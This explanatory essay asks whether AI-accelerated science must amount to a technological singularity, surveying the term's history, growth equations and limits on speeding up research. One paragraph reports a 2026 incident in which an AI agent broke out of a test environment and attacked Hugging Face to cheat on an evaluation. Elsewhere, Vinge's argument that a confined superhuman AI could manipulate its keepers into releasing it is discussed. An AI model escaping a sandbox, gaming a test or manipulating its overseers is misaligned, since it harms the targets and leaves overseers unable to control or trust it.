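# Does AI-driven acceleration of science and technology require a technological singularity?

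## What does a technological singularity mean, and what is being asked?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes the world so quickly or deeply that human life no longer resembles what came before. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which an equation goes to infinity and no longer gives a useful answer. Physicists found such a point in their models of the centre of a black hole. SF Encyclopedia, a science fiction reference work, explains that writers then borrowed the word for a future in which technology accelerates "off the map".

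The idea of a technological singularity matters more now that AI might compress decades of scientific and technical progress into a few years. Some writers assume that this would be a singularity, a point past which people could no longer follow or influence events. Others hold that progress could be very fast while people kept choosing its direction. They disagree partly about what could happen and partly about the word "singularity", which has had many meanings since the 1950s.

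### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest use of the term that historians of the idea cite is secondhand. It appears in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) long memorial to his friend, a mathematician and one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a passage about von Neumann's talk with his friends, straight after his worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science. It does not mention thinking machines or who would be in control.

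The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced machines into the idea in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

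Quotations of Good often stop there, including the one on organism.earth, a site that collects them. The sentence goes on, and Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, prints the rest: all this holds if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So Good treated the explosion and the control of it as two separate matters. He expected the first to follow from the machine's abilities, and he made the second a condition. (He was also in favour of building the thing. His opening sentence is that human survival depends on it.)

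Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. According to a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he first used the term on a panel in 1982. It appeared in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. There he argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding" when they did. His concern was partly professional, because a novelist setting a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

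Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay for a NASA symposium contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, about prediction, is that the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded". The second, about control, is that from the human point of view the change will be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

Vinge gave two separate arguments for the second claim. The first is that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined. He compares the machine to a prisoner locked in a house whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argues, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. The second is that governments could not prevent such a machine by banning it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that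 someone else gets there first. Both arguments might be right, but neither follows from rapid technological progress, because the first depends on the gap between the machine's thinking and its keepers', and the second depends on rivalry between people.

On his account, people can still influence the singularity before it happens, but not after. "We are the initiators", he wrote, and like someone about to set off an avalanche, people can choose the initial conditions, even if the right nudge is hard to identify.

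Vinge also insisted that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", not speed. He thought von Neumann had still had normal progress in mind. Vinge allowed that superhuman minds could come from human enhancement as well as AI. Without them, he expected a glut of technical riches that the world would never properly absorb. On his own terms, then, technical plenty can occur without a singularity.

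### One word, many claims

Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute later reviewed the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and found nine meanings of the term.

| Meaning | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
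| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into existence |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to new forms of organisation, for instance with artificial minds succeeding humanity |
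| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, and ends in a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date |

Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find the last of these meanings plausible, though some growth equations do behave that way. He also complains that writers mix the meanings on the list, treating several things that would probably happen together as one thing, when nothing guarantees that they would.

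Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and one of the best-known writers on the dangers of superhuman machines, had earlier divided the field more coarsely, into three schools. He attributed to each a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The accelerating-change school, whose main advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, for example, would require playing as well as Deep Blue. The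 intelligence-explosion school, which descends from Good and in which Yudkowsky counted himself, holds that smarter minds can design still smarter minds. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process hits physical limits.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a forecast for 2099 is predicting what the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. They are also assuming a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would have broken long before then. Nobody can therefore consistently believe in the singularity in all three strong senses.

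Neither scheme has a separate category for loss of control. Sandberg's phase transition comes closest, since humanity presumably would not steer a world in which artificial minds had succeeded it. The omission is strange, given how prominent control is in Vinge's essay, and it may be one reason why people so often include loss of control in the other claims without arguing for it separately. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), the word "singularity" is used inconsistently and is now uncommon among researchers in the field.

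### Kurzweil's version and Altman's

Outside that circle the word is widely used, in senses that require much less than Vinge's. Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near*, the 2005 book that made the term popular, defines it as a coming period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". This definition requires change to be fast, deep and irreversible, but it doesn't require that nobody directs the change. Farming also transformed human life irreversibly, so irreversibility alone is not enough to show that a change is undirected.

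Kurzweil's forecast depends on the idea that information technology develops exponentially and at a predictable rate, according to a short note on the book in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011). He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Kurzweil's *Reinventing humanity* describes this merger as people combining their brain power with their computer power, so human beings would be part of whatever was accelerating.

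Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave the word its mildest sense yet in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025. The essay opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from which not even light returns, but the future Altman describes is calm. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. Researchers might do a decade's worth of work in a year, or in a month, but he thinks living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable", because the singularity "happens bit by bit" and each new wonder soon becomes routine.

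Altman's "gentle singularity" is very fast progress with people still in charge, whereas Vinge used "singularity" for a change that leaves them no longer in charge. Altman partly assumes the gentleness, because the path he recommends begins with solving the alignment problem, meaning a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards what people collectively want. A gentle transition is much easier to believe in once that step has succeeded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

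Public comments in July 2026 used "singularity" in different senses. An AI agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman told a podcast "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk agreed on social media. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He thought a singularity would require both a loss of control over the AI and an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The agent had crossed a boundary, but it was pursuing a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut it down. Altman and Jackson could agree on all the facts about that month and still disagree about whether the singularity had come, because they used the word differently.

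### The strict sense

A singularity in the strict sense is a transition after which people can no longer follow what is happening or influence where it goes. This definition keeps the alarming part of Vinge's idea but leaves out the rate of progress, so that one can ask how the two are related. It also leaves out Jackson's condition that the AI have goals of its own, because people might lose their influence in other ways. Half of Vinge's argument was that they might lose it to a race between companies or states that none of them could risk leaving.

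If "singularity" merely means very fast progress, then a great acceleration of science and technology is a singularity by definition, and we don't need evidence to decide whether one requires the other. In the strict sense, the question is whether people could still understand and steer a world in which decades of progress arrived in years. Theory and evidence can both help answer that.

To say that acceleration "requires" a singularity is also a strong claim, because it means that acceleration can't happen without one. A single workable path to acceleration on which people keep their understanding and influence would refute it, even if that path were narrow. Answering "no" is therefore not reassuring by itself, since the world might still be unlikely to take that path.

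### Speed, comprehension and influence

Speed, comprehension and influence can each vary. Speed is how much science and technology advance in a given time; doing a decade's research in a year would be a tenfold acceleration. Comprehension is people's ability, with help from tools and each other, to explain what researchers or machines have found or done, why, and with what limits. Influence is people's ability to choose, redirect, slow or stop a course of development.

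Comprehension in this sense has to mean people's collective understanding. If a singularity meant that no individual could keep up, it would have happened before 1957. Ulam mentions that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, deplored that no single person could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of a third of pure mathematics.

People could stop understanding what is happening in at least two ways, both illustrated by quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, change comes so fast that the effort of keeping up overwhelms everyone. In the 2001 interview, Vinge says the world after the singularity would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". Slowing down would help with the problem Stiegler describes, but much less with Vinge's if the ideas themselves were beyond human minds.

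Influence is distinct from both, and especially from prediction. A taxi passenger in a strange city can't predict which street the driver will take next, but she chose the destination, and she can change it, ask him to slow down, or get out. If he instead announced every turn in advance but ignored everything she said, she could predict the whole journey without influencing it. Speed still matters, because a faster car gives her less time to notice a wrong turn and object. Her influence always depends on the driver listening to her, which is Good's condition again.

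A defender of Vinge could rightly reply that steering takes some foresight, since the passenger's instructions would be random if she had no idea where any road led. But she only needs to know roughly what will follow if she asks for one thing rather than another, not the list of streets. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have named its next move against a grandmaster, but they could expect it to play for a win, and they could switch it off. Detailed prediction is almost certain to fail in any fast-moving science, because anyone who could write down next year's discovery in full would already have made it. That failure does not show that people have lost influence. They would have lost it if their choices no longer made any difference, or none that they could foresee.

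A loss of human influence doesn't require acceleration either. In one of the models that Sandberg reviews, machine intelligence starts very low and improves at a constant rate. People notice little for a long time. When it then passes through and beyond the fairly narrow range of human ability, it seems to them to leap suddenly, although its rate of improvement hasn't changed. Machines could overtake people this way at an unremarkable pace, and whether people kept their influence would depend on what they had arranged beforehand.

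Several terms describe how the acceleration might come about. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build even better ones. *AI R&D automation* is the share of AI research and development that AI systems do in place of people. An *intelligence explosion* can be defined measurably as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

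Recursive self-improvement can be partial. In 2025 Altman described researchers' use of existing AI tools to help create better AI systems as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that this was not an AI autonomously rewriting its own code. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates recursive self-improvement into loops through software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, where the only delay is the time needed to train a new model. Chip production would probably come last, because it requires building new factories.

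These terms all describe who does the work and how quickly it goes, but the share of work that AI systems do is a poor measure of who is in charge. A laboratory could hand nine tenths of its experiments to AI systems while its staff decide what to build and when to stop, and another could automate much less but let the systems set the direction. Whether a self-improving loop has to run away once it has closed depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one.

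## Does accelerating progress have to end in a singularity?

The kind of growth the loop produces depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount every year. If it starts at 100 and gains 10 a year, it takes ten years to reach 200 and another twenty to reach 400. A quantity that grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest, gains the same percentage every year, so every doubling takes equally long. If the percentage keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

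If doubling times keep shrinking, a quantity can become infinite at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells a toy model of this that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, published in 1985. Computing speeds double every two years, and AI systems take over all the work of keeping that up. Once speeds have doubled, these AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so in the model computers become infinitely fast after four years. Exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, stays finite at every date.

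Sandberg noticed that economists tended to pick growth equations in which knowledge can't become infinite in finite time, because they considered that impossible. He thought this was too strict. An equation doesn't need to hold forever, and one that goes to infinity in 2050, say, might still describe the 2030s very well.

### The research equation

Most current work on an AI-driven acceleration uses an equation from the economics of innovation, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI research. (The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.) They write it as

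dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
- E is effective research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. With λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress. With λ = 0.5 it raises the speed by only about 41%, because the newcomers partly duplicate other people's work.
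- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0, a team of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. With β = 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.

Ideas seem to get harder to find, as Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb documented in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chan and colleagues summarise the finding: in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress took substantially more research labour once the easy discoveries had gone. Steady progress therefore depended on hiring more and more researchers, which is slow. The United States took seven decades to multiply its number of researchers a hundredfold.

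If AI systems do all the research, E no longer depends on hiring. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives the growth rate, the proportion by which A rises in a given time:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant, so everything depends on whether λ is larger than β. Economists usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call it the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of new ideas, and the growth rate rises with every improvement. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress is exponential. When r is below 1, difficulty wins and the growth rate falls. (Ord uses the letter r for a different expression, 1 + λ − β, but that also exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds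 β.)

The step from A to E is most reliable when software improves by needing less compute to run. Software can also become smarter, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that E still rises in proportion to A, but admit this is questionable.

### Nineteen months to infinity

In a supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if λ were 1.40 and β were 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency.

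| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Software quality | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2× | 1.3× |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8× | 2.3× |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32× | 3.9× |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128× | 6.6× |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512× | 11× |

After about 17 months, then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so work that used to take a year takes about five weeks.

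Chan and colleagues stop there, but their equation can be extended. If every doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) months, or about 19. The model reaches a tenfold pace after 17 months and an infinite pace less than two months later. The twentieth doubling would take less than a day and the fortieth about five minutes.

No laboratory could work like that, since a large training run can currently take three months or more. Chan and colleagues say that the model breaks down in this limit. Researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and hardware speed is limited. Computation also has physical limits, so r must eventually drop below 1, although nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than anything in the table.

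The dates also depend on the inputs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months. Starting from that figure, progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 23 months and the infinite point after 25.

Halving λ to 0.70 and changing nothing else makes r about 0.69, so each doubling takes 24% longer than the one before. Progress never quite stops, but the first nine doublings take about nine years instead of 17 months, and by then the growth rate has fallen to about a seventh of its starting value.

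A fading process can still deliver a great deal in a short time, because automation would also raise the level from which it starts. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computing power of one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Suppose, more modestly, that automation multiplied research labour by a hundred overnight. With λ at 0.70, the pace of progress would jump 25-fold and then sink back to its old level over about 18 months. In those 18 months software quality would double fifteen times, compared with four times at the old pace. That is more than five years of progress in a year and a half, from a loop that mathematically fizzles out. (It does assume that a hundred times as many researchers could all find something useful to do.)

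### How well does anyone know r?

The values in the worked example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Ho and Whitfill (2025). They compared how fast software had improved in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models with the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9.

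Those estimates are very uncertain. Only the 90% interval for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The other two run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so each is consistent with either runaway growth or a fizzle.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt their own data, because counting papers about language leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They therefore also compared growth in software efficiency with growth in OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025, which gave an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold. They add that if computing power for experiments stayed fixed while the number of AI researchers grew, a standard economic assumption would cut every estimate of r to about a third of its value, putting them all below 1.

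The λ of 1.40 also looks suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by 2.6, whereas λ in Jones's model is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. One plausible explanation is that computing power was growing rapidly in the same years, and the estimated effect of researchers includes some of the effect of computing power. Chan and colleagues warn of this problem, which would make the true r lower than the estimates.

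Other errors push in the opposite direction. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as giving a model better tools. And if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, then smarter systems add more to E than the equation implies. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

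Forethought reviewed similar data and concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put r above 1. That conclusion is reasonable if computing power turns out not to be much of an obstacle, but the case is not strong enough to rely on the 17 months, let alone the 19.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Scientists have tried an equation of this kind before. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, fitted one to the history of the human population. They used 24 estimates of world population between the years 0 and 1958, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, and arrived at

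dN/dt = a · N^(1+k)

where N is the number of people, a is a constant and the best value for k is about 1. So the growth rate is proportional to the population itself, and a world with twice as many people grows at twice the percentage. On such a curve the population doubles every time the remaining time halves. The formula gave 2.7 billion people for 1960 and an infinite number for Friday, 13 November 2026.

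The exact day may have been a joke, since von Foerster supposedly chose his own birthday, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. In Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, he says that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will be "squeezed to death", though the magazine adds that he did not expect an infinite population.

There is still a sensible idea behind the curve. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg describes, more people have more ideas, and the resulting better technology feeds more people, who have more ideas in turn. The research equation contains the same loop, with AI systems in place of people.

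For a long time the population kept up with the formula. Umpleby's list of the debate includes a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the final date. It fell behind around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post that compares the curve with later data. One year before the final date, the formula with k at 1 gives about 180 billion people, while the actual population was about eight billion.

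In the equation, the population growth rate keeps rising, reaching about 3% a year by the early 1990s. But Alexander (2019) points out in *1960*, an essay on the failed forecast, that population growth slowed in the 1960s. The population stayed close to the curve for decades afterwards because slower growth takes that long to have a visible effect on a large population.

The reason growth slowed matters for the comparison with AI. The blog post's explanation is that the model had no limit on resources. Sandberg instead cites Francis Heylighen, who thinks that people switched to having fewer children and investing more in each. His explanation seems better, since birth rates fell earliest in rich countries, which had the most resources to spare. Technology kept improving, but it no longer led to more people, and the equation had no term for what parents wanted.

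Alexander suggests that AI could close the loop again, because it could convert money into researchers without waiting for anyone to be born. So the failure of the population forecast doesn't mean that an AI-driven loop would also fail, though it shows that an equation can fit nearly two thousand years of data and still leave out the factor that later makes its forecast wrong.

### Infinity needs ever shorter loops

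Progress can also keep accelerating forever without ever becoming infinite. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In one, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, while in the other, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked in economic data for signs that a singularity was approaching. He argued that the key question is how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs to production, and his tests suggested that a singularity was not near. But his tests covered the whole economy, and work at an AI laboratory could start to accelerate long before the effect appeared in national statistics.

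Ord argues that the finite type is much more likely for AI. It doesn't occur in equations like Jones's, which raise A to some power, because any growth faster than exponential in those equations reaches infinity in finite time. But if dA/dt is proportional to A · log(A), growth is doubly exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date. Although Kurzweil is the best-known champion of the singularity, he preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. On its own, this example is only a curiosity, since few equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but always finite.

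Accounting for the time each loop takes makes the gap much wider. A company trains a model, the model helps to design its successor, and the company has to train that one too. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If it can never drop below one day, only a finite number of trips fit between now and any future date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date no matter how large the gains are. A can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period.

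If the generation time shrinks that quickly, the size of the gains hardly matters. Ord shows that adding the same small amount to A on every trip would be enough to produce a singularity. If the generation time shrinks slightly too slowly, even gains that grow extremely fast never produce one.

This is easy to miss because the worked example gives only the doubling time. Doubling times can shrink because each round of designing, training and testing a new system takes less time, or because each round brings a bigger gain. Bigger gains alone can push the doubling time towards zero without ever producing an infinite value. The figure of 19 months therefore holds only if the length of each round also falls towards zero.

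Ord considers that highly unlikely. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that is a tiny part of AI development, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. He thinks it plausible that progress would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate while AI shortens the loop, settle into a much steeper exponential at machine speed, and then level off near some limit.

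He also warns that nobody could tell from early measurements which kind of growth was under way. If an AI system's abilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, they would never reach infinity, though people might well conclude that they would. Whether a process reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, and slow growth in one stretch can be offset by faster growth later. That weakens every estimate of r, since an r above 1 over the past decade is only limited evidence about what happens after full automation.

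### Too many researchers at once

A further problem with λ is that, in the standard equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. The equation therefore implies that a big enough team could make any amount of progress in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

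AI research has similar limits. Many of the computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments side by side but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. A million AI researchers also need a million useful things to do, and they have to learn from one another's results. Trammell's proposal is that at any moment there is a ceiling on how much research effort people and machines can use at once, and that raising it takes research of its own. What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

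- If it rises at least as fast as the available research effort, the standard result survives.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI researchers might be far easier to coordinate than human ones. They can start with identical knowledge, without years of education, and share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects that the switch to AI could raise the ceiling substantially all at once. Their similarity is also a weakness, because copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell remarks that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein.

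Researchers have barely begun to measure any of this. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and recording when the extra agents start to duplicate work. He still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, so his argument is mainly a reason to doubt confident predictions of when it will happen. It is also a reason to doubt the sudden 25-fold jump in the fading example above, which would need a very high ceiling from the first day.

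### What the equations leave out

Even if all these objections failed and r stayed well above 1 for years, the equations would not describe a singularity in the strict sense, because they have no term for what people understand or can stop. A measures software and E measures research labour, so human decisions enter only indirectly. The research continues because somebody keeps the chips running and lets the AI systems use them, and anyone who switched off half the machines would cut E. The curves show what happens if nobody intervenes. Forethought explicitly describes its forecast as what would happen by default, and notes that powerful people might coordinate to avoid a bad outcome.

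A measure of ability can even reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If a system becomes perfectly reliable at a task, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%. He makes a similar point about the research organisation METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would perform that kind of task flawlessly but might still lack creativity.

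People can also fall behind without progress ever becoming infinite. If software quality kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would rise 40-fold in the two years a government might take to draft a law and bring it into force. Ord thinks even a tenfold speed-up that leaves the shape of the curve unchanged could be dangerous, because AI capabilities might speed up more than safety research, careful deliberation inside companies, or society's ability to understand and respond. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research could lose the expertise they need to spot its faults.

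People's ability to understand and influence progress depends on how fast it goes compared with how fast they can respond, and r is a poor guide to that. With λ at 1.05 and β at 1, the equation runs to infinity, yet the pace of progress less than doubles in the first five years. The fading loop with its hundredfold workforce never reaches infinity, but most of its fifteen doublings come in the first six months.

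## How much could AI speed up science and technology in the physical world?

The doublings in those equations are of software, which a company can copy and test inside its own data centre. A new medicine also has to go through laboratories, hospitals and government offices, which don't become twice as fast when an AI model improves. How much AI could speed up science in general depends on what research needs besides thinking.

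### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the main argument for very fast but finite acceleration. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he assumes that "powerful AI" exists and considers what would happen in the following five to ten years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, to create what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

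An air force needs planes as well as pilots, so recruiting more pilots achieves little once the planes run out. Amodei thinks intelligence works the same way, and he lists five kinds of limit that such a country would run into:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and scientists often can't design one experiment until they have seen the results of the one before.
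- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but their accelerators produce too little data to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, for example, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and politics. Amodei's examples of technologies that work but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
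- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

He therefore rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within "seconds or days", which is what he takes "the Singularity" to mean. He also rejects the opposite view, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because most of these limits loosen with time. For example, AI systems could devise a cell experiment that replaces a slow animal experiment, or help build the bigger accelerator.

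Amodei guesses that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. Arguably, more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or a better microscope. He thinks a much larger supply of talent could raise the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general.

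The CRISPR delay is good evidence that a shortage of ideas can hold biology back, since the 25 years weren't spent waiting for an experiment to finish. But it is a hand-picked case, and the overall speedup also depends on the rest of biology, which Amodei thinks mostly follows from the big discoveries. If it didn't, and half of all progress became ten times faster while the other half kept its old pace, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of his range.

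Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The average pace is the same if the 1,000 years take ten, but ten years leave time for several rounds of experiments, each informed by the last, whereas in a single year nearly everything would have to work the first time.

### Ten years of work, four of them thinking

Suppose that a new treatment takes ten years to develop. Researchers spend four of those years thinking, which includes reading, designing experiments and analysing results. The other six go on trials, building and approval. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

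If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks. The six years don't change, so the whole development takes 6.04 years instead of ten, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. Making the thinking infinitely fast would save just two more weeks.

In general, if steps that take up a share p of the total time become s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Here p is 0.4, so however large s is, the whole process can't become more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times faster unless the remaining slow steps also speed up.

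| Speed of thinking | Speed of trials, building and approval | Total time | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | As now | 10 years | 1× |
| 100× | As now | 6.04 years | 1.7× |
| 100× | 2× | 3.04 years | 3.3× |
| 100× | 4× | 1.54 years | 6.5× |
| 100× | 6.25× | 1 year | 10× |

A tenfold gain requires trials, building and approval to take no more than about 50 weeks in total, so a single year-long step that can't be shortened would rule it out.

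Amodei estimates that a new drug could take about a year from start to finish, which is what the tenfold case needs. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and doctors need huge studies to tell such a small benefit from chance. In a simple comparison of two groups, detecting an effect three times as large takes about a ninth as many patients. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works, as they did with the COVID vaccines, which took nine months.

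This argument is convincing for a drug that cures an infection in a week. It is much less convincing for a treatment against ageing, which takes decades, unless researchers find measurements in the body that reliably predict the outcome. Amodei notes that if AI did double the human lifespan within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years, people might not know it by then.

The calculation covers how long one development takes, but not how many can happen at once. With many more good ideas, and enough staff and patients, hospitals could run ten times as many trials at the same time. The number of new treatments per year would then rise tenfold even if each still took six years.

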